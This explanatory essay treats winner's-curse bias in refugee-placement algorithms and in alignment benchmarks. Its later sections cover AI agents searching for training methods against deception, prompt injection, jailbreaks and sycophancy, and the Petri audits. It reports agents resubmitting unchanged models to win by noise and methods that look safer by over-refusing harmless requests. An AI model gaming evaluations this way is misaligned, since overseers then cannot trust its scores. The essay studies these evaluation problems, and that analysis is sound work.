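- **The model performs well.** It predicts accurately, gives similar results on resampled data, and is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the refugees with a predicted chance of 30% do find work. Accuracy was the most common defence, in 25 papers.
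- **Past placement was random.** Differences between cities then don't simply reflect an agency's habit of sending certain people to certain places.
- **The model is flexible enough.** The true relationship is among those it could learn.
- **The researchers split the data.** One model makes the assignment, and another, trained on separate data, evaluates it. Only four papers did this.

The first defence fails because an accuracy test uses refugees in the cities where they actually lived. The algorithm proposes other combinations of people and cities, and tends to pick those whose predictions are too high. A model can be accurate for nearly everyone in the test data and still be wrong about the combinations the algorithm picks.

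### How two separately trained models share a bias

Let R be the error in the evaluating model's prediction for a given refugee and city. The model-based estimate is then, on average,

V + the average of R over the combinations that the algorithm chose.

If R comes only from chance variation in a separate training sample, it averages zero over the chosen combinations and the estimate is right. But part of R may come from the training method. A second model trained the same way will then make the same error, and the algorithm will already have picked the combinations for which that error is favourable. This breaks the condition that the second measure's error averages zero whatever the first measure's errors are.

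One cause of the remaining bias is a model of the wrong shape. In a toy example from Bastani and colleagues, the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, reaches 10 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to zero at the maximum dose of 1. A researcher with unlimited data on randomly chosen doses fits a straight line through zero. The line has a slope of 9.95 and explains 96% of the variation in benefit. It predicts the greatest benefit, 9.95, at a dose of 1, but the real benefit there is zero. A second researcher with separate data would fit the same line and confirm the mistake. In Garrabrant's terms, this is extremal Goodhart.

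#### A bias caused by regularization

A model of the right shape can also have this problem if it uses regularization. The second toy example has two cities, A and B, and one characteristic x, a skill score with mean zero and standard deviation one. A refugee's outcome is 10x plus noise in either city, so it doesn't matter who goes where. In the past, a lottery sent only one refugee in 1,000 to A and the rest to B.

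The researcher's model allows skill to matter more in one city than in the other. Leaving out a term for the city's general effect, which is zero here, it predicts

c · x in city A, and (c + d) · x in city B.

The correct values are c = 10 and d = 0. But nearly all the data come from B, and data from B show only that c + d is about 10. Ridge regression, a common form of regularization, adds a penalty proportional to c² + d². This sum is 100 for the correct values but only 50 for c = 5 and d = 5. So if the penalty outweighs the little evidence from A, the regression splits the effect almost equally between c and d.

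| Skill score | True outcome in either city | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| +1 | +10 | +5 | +10 |

The model is right about B and wrong about A. It is too optimistic about low-skilled refugees in A, so the algorithm sends everyone with a negative score there and everyone else to B. The predicted average outcome is

10 · E[x · 1{x > 0}] + 5 · E[x · 1{x < 0}] = 3.99 − 1.99 = 2.0.

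The true average is zero. A second ridge regression on separate data would split the effect in the same way and also predict a gain of about 2.0. The usual checks would not reveal the problem because, with one refugee in 1,000 in city A, the mistake adds only 0.025 to the average squared error on past placements, compared with 1 from the noise. All four defences hold in this example, and replacing 10 with a larger number can make the false gain as large as one likes.

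The bias would disappear if the researcher collected enough data from A and reduced the penalty. But in the theorem by Bastani and colleagues, placements in A become rarer as the dataset grows, so the false gain remains even as the model's overall error goes to zero.

The example also has no capacity limits, and the algorithm sends half the refugees to city A, which used to receive one in 1,000. If A could still take only that many, the false gain would be about 0.02 instead of 2.0. The simulation did have capacity limits, but its second models were trained on resamples of the same data, so they shared some of the first model's noise as well as its systematic bias. The examples therefore prove that bias can survive a split, but they don't show how much would remain in a realistic matching problem.

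### Where splitting does work

Bastani and colleagues accept that splitting works when the evaluation is unbiased. IPW on held-out refugees is unbiased if the placement probabilities are known. A model with the right shape and no regularization is also unbiased, but it would often be too unstable to use. Splitting also works in the more familiar problem of choosing among a few options, where researchers usually have an unbiased estimate for each one.

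A biased model can still help to reduce the noise in IPW. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) starts with the model's prediction for every refugee in the proposed city, then uses the matching refugees to correct it. If m(i) is the prediction for refugee i in the proposed city, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ [ m(i) + 1{c(i) = g(i)} · (Y(i) − m(i))/p(i) ].

In the four-person example, the predictions average 65%. Refugee 1 found work and had a predicted chance of 80%, so her correction is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Refugee 4 did not find work and had a predicted chance of 70%, so the correction is 2 × (−0.7) = −1.4. The two corrections sum to −1.0, which, divided by four people, lowers the average by 25 points to 40%.

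If the probabilities are right and the model was trained on separate data, the correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. A good model leaves small errors to correct, so the estimate is less noisy than the IPW estimate. With many cities, the estimate can still be very noisy.

### Model-free estimates from real placements

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to both teams before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, in which they re-estimated the American gains with IPW and AIPW. They used placements by the agency Global Refuge, which they describe as effectively random for refugees without ties to a particular place. One set of estimates used the same data, models and assignments as the 2018 article. Another used all placements from 2016 and a newer model,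 Bayesian additive regression trees.

The table gives gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The existing employment rate was about 34% in each case.

| Assignment | Model-based gain | IPW | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original from 2018 | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| Newer model, everyone placed at once | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Newer model, placed in order of arrival | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |

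Bansak and colleagues tried ten versions in all, varying how they calculated the placement probabilities and whether they merged the smallest locations. Every estimate was positive. The model-based gain was higher than the IPW estimate in four versions and lower in six, so it was not consistently too optimistic. They conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the 2018 results.

The estimates are too noisy to establish that. The IPW gains ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and four of the ten intervals included zero. If the true gain from the original assignment were 5 points, the model would have overstated it by 8, and 5 would still lie well inside both intervals in the first row. The ten versions also reuse many of the same refugees, so they are not independent tests. The evidence for some gain is stronger, because a variant of AIPW that uses the observed share of matches in each city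 gave intervals above zero in all ten versions.

Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization may have made their models' predictions too conservative. If some refugees really do much better in certain cities, a model that pulls its predictions towards the average will understate those differences. It may still find a good assignment but predict too small a gain. The simulation had no such differences, so any the model found were false. Regularization can therefore bias the estimate in either direction, and researchers can't tell which from the model alone.

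### A randomised trial in Switzerland

The most direct second measure is to place new refugees with the algorithm and see how many find work. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues did this with the Swiss migration authority in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026). Between January 2020 and June 2023, the authority randomly divided about 2,000 cases, each an individual or a family, into two groups. The algorithm recommended a canton, the Swiss equivalent of a state, for each case in one group, while a program drew cantons at random for the other. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton and set of nationalities, so the algorithm couldn't raise employment by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs. Neither the placement officers nor the refugees knew which group a case was in, and the officers followed 97% of the recommendations.

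A trial like this is much less noisy than IPW because it doesn't depend on chance matches. Nearly everyone in the first group went where the algorithm recommended. Over three years, adults in the control group worked in 22.3% of months on average. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 4.33. The real gain was therefore probably above zero, but its size is uncertain.

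The 2018 article predicted that matching in Switzerland would raise employment in the third year from 15% to 26%, or 11 points. In the closest comparison from the trial, employment after 36 months rose by 4.6 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.5. The shortfall doesn't measure the winner's curse, because the trial tested a more limited version of the method. The 2018 version had no nationality quotas, used more information about each refugee and assigned a whole year's arrivals at once. The trial also began just before the pandemic, with models trained on earlier data.

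Bansak and colleagues also compared the predicted and actual gains from the assignment they put into practice. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points in the share of months worked, and the actual gain was 3.9 (interval 1.1 to 6.7). It also predicted a gain for those placed in 2020 and 2021, but the actual effect was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute the difference to the pandemic, which may have changed which cantons suited which refugees.

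The researchers had warned in their registered plan that the pandemic might weaken the predictions, but they had not planned to report the later years separately. Quoting only the 3.9 points means choosing the better part of the results, so that figure may be too high. The 2.2 points for all years doesn't have this problem, because they chose that measure before they received any employment data.

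## Alignment benchmarks: which tests to train on and which to hold back

The Swiss migration authority could check its algorithm by counting how many people found work. Developers of language models have no comparable outcome for measuring alignment, the degree to which a model reliably behaves as its developers and users intend. They rely on benchmarks that each test for one kind of failure, such as deception. Using a benchmark to improve a model makes it less reliable as a check on that model, so developers have to decide which benchmarks to use for improvement and which to hold back for checking.

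### How AI agents searched for training methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to improve open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the earlier results, proposed a method and trained the model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and added the result to a leaderboard that all five agents could see. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the questions. The rules forbade them to train on benchmark data or on answers from a stronger model.

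The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. If the untrained model is honest 50% of the time and the trained one 90%, the method has closed 80% of the gap. The leaderboard ranked methods by the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which punishes uneven results. Gains of 80%, 50% and 20% give 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 50%, and a method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero. The best method against sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but scored only 26% overall, which implies less than 10% on the third.

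In the two-measure model, the candidates are the training methods, and a method's true value V is how much it reduces the failure in real use.

### Optimised benchmarks, a held-out benchmark and an audit

| Tests | Who used the results to choose | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five optimised benchmarks | The agents, to rank methods and decide what to try next | First measure |
| One held-out benchmark | The researchers, to pick one of the leading methods | Second measure for the top-ranked method, validation set for the picked one |
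| Petri, an audit by simulated conversation | Nobody | Test set |

The agents never learned which benchmark the researchers had held out, so its scores provide a second measure of the method at the top of the leaderboard.

The researchers then took the top three methods on the leaderboard and picked the one with the highest score on the same held-out benchmark. This made the benchmark a validation set for the picked method, so that method's score on it tends to be too high. The benchmarks average about 200 questions each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the three methods were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average. An unbiased estimate for the picked method has to come from Petri.

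### Scores on the optimised and held-out benchmarks

The table gives the share of the gap that the best method closed on the optimised benchmarks, next to the held-out benchmark.

| Failure | Gap closed on optimised benchmarks | Methods proposed | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the user's goal) | 96% | 44 | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
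| Deception | 82% | 163 | DeceptionBench, with new incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 151 | InjecAgent, where the model uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (helping with a disguised harmful request) | 67% | 152 | StrongREJECT, with another kind of disguise |
| Social bias | 60% | 170 | Stories about two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 209 | Questions on a European privacy law |
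| Power seeking | 41% | 162 | Text adventures that the agents' scores left out |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 40% | 200 | SummEdits, on checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 188 | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's wrong belief) | 26% | 221 | SYCON-Bench, where the user keeps pushing |

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had no effect beyond the optimised benchmarks, the chance of winning all ten would be about 1 in 1,000, so some of the improvement carries over. It is harder to tell how much, because Chen and colleagues plot the held-out scores without printing their values. Anthropic's summary says the agents closed 26% to 96% of the "safety gap", but those figures are scores on the optimised benchmarks and don't estimate how much less a model would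 deceive or flatter people elsewhere.

The researchers also applied the picked methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the held-out benchmark persisted. This shows that the methods work on more than one model, but the test reuses the benchmark used to pick them. A method that happened to suit those 200 or so questions may suit them again on a larger model. Petri audits of the larger models don't have this problem, and in them the methods did at least as well as the untrained model.

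### How much of the top score is luck

Chen and colleagues point out that the winning score is the best of roughly 150, so it is "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations". To estimate the possible bias roughly, suppose there are three benchmarks of 200 questions, the untrained model scores 50% on each, and every method truly raises this to 90%. Each method then closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score, and its measured result has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The best of 150 such results would be about 6.5 points too high if their errors were independent.

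The real excess at that level should be smaller, because the methods differed widely in quality and were tested on the same questions. Luck can account for only a small part of the 82% on deception. It may matter more for sycophancy, because the same calculation gives an excess of about 10 points for methods that truly close 26% of the gap.

The caveat matters most when comparing the agents with people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for training methods and received 30 proposals covering seven of the failures. On deception, Anthropic reports that the best method from each of several agent runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while all six human proposals closed 20% on average. When Anthropic compares only the best method from each side, the agents' method is ahead by only 20%. The agents also chose from far more candidates, which by the rough calculation gave them about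 three extra points from luck. The people could not revise their proposals after seeing a score, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

In 26 of about 1,600 cases, some agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that noise would raise its score. One of these entries reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues excluded them all, but a search that tests many nearly identical methods benefits from luck in the same way.

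The baselines may also be slightly biased. For each failure, the researchers chose the model with the most room to improve, which favours models that scored low partly by chance and makes the improvement look a little larger than it is. The questions are the same before and after training, so some of that bad luck should persist and reduce this effect.

### What the Petri audits found

In a Petri audit, one language model generates a scenario and exchanges messages with the model being tested to try to elicit a particular failure. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. The audits ran for one, three or five turns. The selected methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

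For two failures, the researchers also audited methods lower on the leaderboard, using 100 conversations per method. They ranked only methods that had passed the capability checks and improved every optimised benchmark.

| Position on the leaderboard | Petri score for deception | Petri score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest 1% | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Lowest 10% | 7.0 | 5.6 |
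| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On Petri, the winner closed 28% of the gap to the best score of 1 for deception and 86% for prompt injection. On the optimised benchmarks, it had closed 82% and 79%. The large difference for deception shows how poorly an optimised score can predict the result of a different test. It doesn't measure the winner's curse, because Petri rates the worst moment of a conversation and the benchmarks measure something else.

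In both cases, nearly all the improvement on Petri came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. The winner was no better than the middle method on deception and only 0.4 points better on prompt injection. The last part of the search may have selected mostly for noise or for quirks of the optimised benchmarks. It may also have produced real gains too small to detect, since each deception score has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they tested only four methods for each failure.

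Two further searches, which required another language model to judge each proposal sufficiently novel, show that ranking methods by optimised score can also mislead. For sycophancy, the new winner had a higher optimised score than the original winner but a worse Petri score, barely better than the untrained model's. For power seeking, the two winners had similar optimised scores, but the new one was much safer on Petri. Someone choosing by the optimised score would have picked the worse method for sycophancy and had no basis for picking the better one for power seeking.

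### What the tests have in common

Chen and colleagues required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the optimised ones, but with different material. For deception, both had to test whether a model lies under pressure, not whether it follows an instruction to lie. This design is a fair test of whether a method carries over to new situations, but it provides little evidence about other forms of the failure.

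The held-out tests differ in how much new material they contain. For privacy violation and power seeking, the held-out questions come from the same benchmark as some of the optimised ones. They can show that a method fits particular games or laws too closely, but probably not that the benchmark defines power seeking wrongly. The held-out tests for prompt injection and hallucination come from other datasets, so they share less with the optimised scores.

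Chen and colleagues use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to both conduct and judge the Petri audits. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model to grade free answers, but the paper's text doesn't name these graders, so a reader can't tell whether Sonnet is one of them. Sonnet belongs to the same family as the agents that designed the methods, and judges with a common origin tend to share errors, as reward models do. The ban on training with a stronger model's answers limits this risk, because the small models didn't learn directly from Claude's writing. A check by people, or by a judge from another family, would reduce it further.

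The results also suggest that several of the tests share an error: a model can look safer simply by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. On StrongREJECT, methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too much closed 95% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 43%. In later searches that optimised Petri scores, the highest-scoring methods also refused too much. An improvement on both kinds of test is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless someone also measures how the model treats harmless requests.

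### Optimising a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether several benchmarks were necessary by having a team of agents optimise only one, a test of prompt injection called Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. It closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap on the two other benchmarks that the main search had optimised, so the trained model was worse than the untrained one on the first and hardly better on the second.

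They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising for a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On the refusal tests that a team had not optimised for, its winning method changed the average score by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can do well on one kind of question without resisting prompt injection in general. Detecting this requires a test in another format, so new questions from the same benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

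Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should by default optimise as many benchmarks as possible. That leaves fewer to hold back, the same trade-off as in splitting a single dataset. A benchmark whose format and judge differ from those of the optimised ones is more useful to hold back, since a similar benchmark adds little as a check and can be optimised too. In an earlier study of automated researchers, Anthropic concluded that the main bottleneck was shifting from ideas to evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

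### When Petri becomes the target

In other experiments, the agents optimised Petri scores directly. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5's best solution closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

Petri is the first measure here, and the 65% score is the best of more than 50 attempts, so it is probably a little too high. The solution may therefore fall short of the released model by more than seven points. Auditing it again with new scenarios would remove the luck from its score, but checking whether it had adapted to the quirks of this audit would require a different auditor and judge.

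The researchers also let 12 agents work for a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour on Petri at once. To prevent agents from easily improving scores through refusals, the researchers rated how much each trained model refused harmless requests and compared the result with the original model's. They rejected a model only if the whole 95% interval for its rating was above a limit.

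On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. The accepted method's refusal rating was 1.047, above the limit of 1.024, and it passed only because the bottom of its interval (1.024 to 1.071) touched the limit. The winner on the 72-billion-parameter model cleared its limit by 0.001. When higher scores go with more refusals, we should expect a search for the highest passing score to end near the limit. Such a search also tends to pick methods whose refusal ratings are low partly by luck.

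The main searches had a similar filter of benchmarks for general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. The winning methods for all ten failures passed it, though each lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With 200 prompts, the filter misses drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Noise could explain any one of these drops, but could hardly explain a drop in all ten cases. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper, Chen and colleagues claim only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

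### Discarding models that fail a test

A developer can use an alignment test as a filter, discarding any trained model that fails, or can train a model to pass the test. Both methods can produce a model that passes, but the chance that this model is aligned can be very different depending on which method the developer used.

Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, and 10% of the models they produce are aligned. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. So half of the 180 models that pass are aligned.

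The same calculation is shorter in odds, the ratio of aligned to misaligned models. Bayes' rule gives

odds after passing = odds before · P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The odds before the test are 1 to 9, and the ratio of the pass rates is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 1 after a pass, or a 50% chance.

A developer who discards failures until a model passes is drawing at random from the models that pass, so the chosen model has exactly a 50% chance of being aligned. Each run has an 18% chance of passing, so the developer needs 1/0.18, or about 5.6 runs on average, including the one that passes. If the runs are independent, the chance of alignment is the same whether the first pass comes on the second run or the fiftieth. Picking the highest of many scores is different, because more candidates mean more luck in the winning score.

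Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. If a small change to a misaligned model would make it pass, training will probably produce that change before it makes the model aligned. In the worst case, all 1,000 models pass and 100 of them are aligned, so a pass gives no information and the chance of alignment is still 10%. This figure is a prediction about how training would behave, whereas the 50% for filtering follows from the assumptions.

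### Between filtering and training

Developers usually look at which models did well and try something similar, rather than sampling ideas blindly, so the test has some influence over the next model. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, read each score before proposing the next method, though they didn't train on benchmark questions.

The experiments with a single benchmark show that such a search can be enough to make a score diverge from what it should measure. A developer who filters with an alignment test and studies every failure can't rely on the 50%. But image-recognition researchers reused their test sets for years with little harm. How much a test degrades depends on how closely the search follows its results, so keeping a test out of the training objective isn't enough to preserve it.

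### Why a pass is not an estimate

The test in the example is right 90% of the time, but a model that passes has only a 50% chance of being aligned. The 90% applies to all the models the developer trains, and every misaligned model that passes is one the test got wrong. If the developer treats a pass as proof of alignment, they overestimate the chance that the model is aligned by 50 percentage points.

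The 50% is calculated from an assumed base rate of 10% and assumed error rates, so, like a shrunken score in the normal model, it isn't a measurement of the model being tested. If the true base rate were 1%, a model with the same pass would have about an 8% chance of being aligned.

A second, untouched test would provide new information, but its raw result isn't unbiased. If a share q of the models that pass the first test are aligned, and the second test has the same error rates and independent errors, it passes a share of

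0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

The developer can get an unbiased estimate of q by subtracting 0.1 from the observed share and dividing by 0.8. For a single model, this gives 112.5% after a pass and −12.5% after a failure. These values average to the right answer, but the correction is useful only for a group of models, and only if the developer knows the test's error rates.

The second test is more useful as another filter. It multiplies the odds of alignment by nine again, from 1 to 1 up to 9 to 1, so a model that passes both tests has a 90% chance of being aligned. The expected number of runs doubles to about 11. The gain is smaller if the tests share errors. Suppose the second test passes 90% of the aligned models that passed the first, but also half of the misaligned ones. Then 81 aligned and 45 misaligned models pass both, and the chance of alignment is only 64%.

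### When training on the test is the better choice

Training on a test can also improve a model's behavior outside the test. If the test rewards honest answers, for example, some models may become more honest in general. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the base odds of alignment times the ratio of aligned models' pass rate to misaligned models' pass rate. Training therefore increases the odds after passing if it raises the base odds by a larger factor than it lowers the ratio.

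| Approach | Aligned before the test | Ratio of pass rates | Aligned after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Train on the test, no real improvement | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Train on the test, some improvement | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| Train on the test, large improvement | 60% | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, the test is useless, but the developer still has a better chance of getting an aligned model than from filtering. If training leaves the ratio at 3, the share of aligned models must rise above 25% to beat the filter. Chen and colleagues' results make such gains plausible, because methods that the agents found by optimising several benchmarks also improved held-out benchmarks and Petri scores. But those gains concern particular failures in small models, and the researchers didn't test whether they last through extensive further training.

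The number of runs a developer can afford also matters. A developer who can pay for only three has a 55% chance that none passes, and must then choose between releasing a model that failed and releasing nothing. Raising the share of aligned models helps even a developer who can pay for only one run.

The developer can also use failures to improve the list of ideas. Suppose one idea in ten always produces an aligned model and the other nine never do. If an idea's first model passes, training a second model with the same idea is like adding an independent test, as long as the test's errors differ between the two models. An idea whose models both pass has a 90% chance of being the good one. A developer who filters models without recording which idea produced each one would lose this information.

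### When the training ideas fail together

The calculation assumes that each run has an independent 10% chance of working. But the people who propose the ideas read the same papers, so the ideas may all depend on the same assumption. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does.

If the developer keeps going, some model will pass in either case. In the bad case it takes ten runs on average, and the model that passes is misaligned. The chance of ending with an aligned model is therefore 10%, the same as with no test.

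The test still helps a developer who pays attention to the failures. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out, and the chance that the second is aligned is back to 10%. After two failures and a pass, the chance for the model that passed is about 1%. After a series of failures, it makes more sense to doubt every model on the list than to keep testing until one passes.

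Automated research could make this problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents' results may be more correlated than people's because the agents share weights, data and training. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the proposals against sycophancy used versions of one technique. When the researchers started five agents with five different human ideas about jailbreaks, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 proposals. A set of 150 similar methods probably provides far fewer than 150 independent chances, though the methods won't necessarily succeed or fail together.

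### Weak tests and rare successes

How much filtering helps also depends on the test's quality and on how many models are aligned to begin with. The table gives the chance that a model that passes the test is aligned.

| Aligned before the test | Aligned models twice as likely to pass | Nine times as likely | Two independent tests, nine times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 45% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 90% |
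| 50% | 67% | 90% | 99% |

If aligned models are rare and the test is weak, filtering raises the chance that a model is aligned only from 1% to 2%. Nobody knows which row or column describes current models. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluations such as Petri are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

Several good tests could make up for a low base rate of aligned models if their errors were independent, but the developer would have to discard many models. If 1% of models are aligned and two independent tests are each right 90% of the time, about one model in 56 passes both, and more than half of those are still misaligned.
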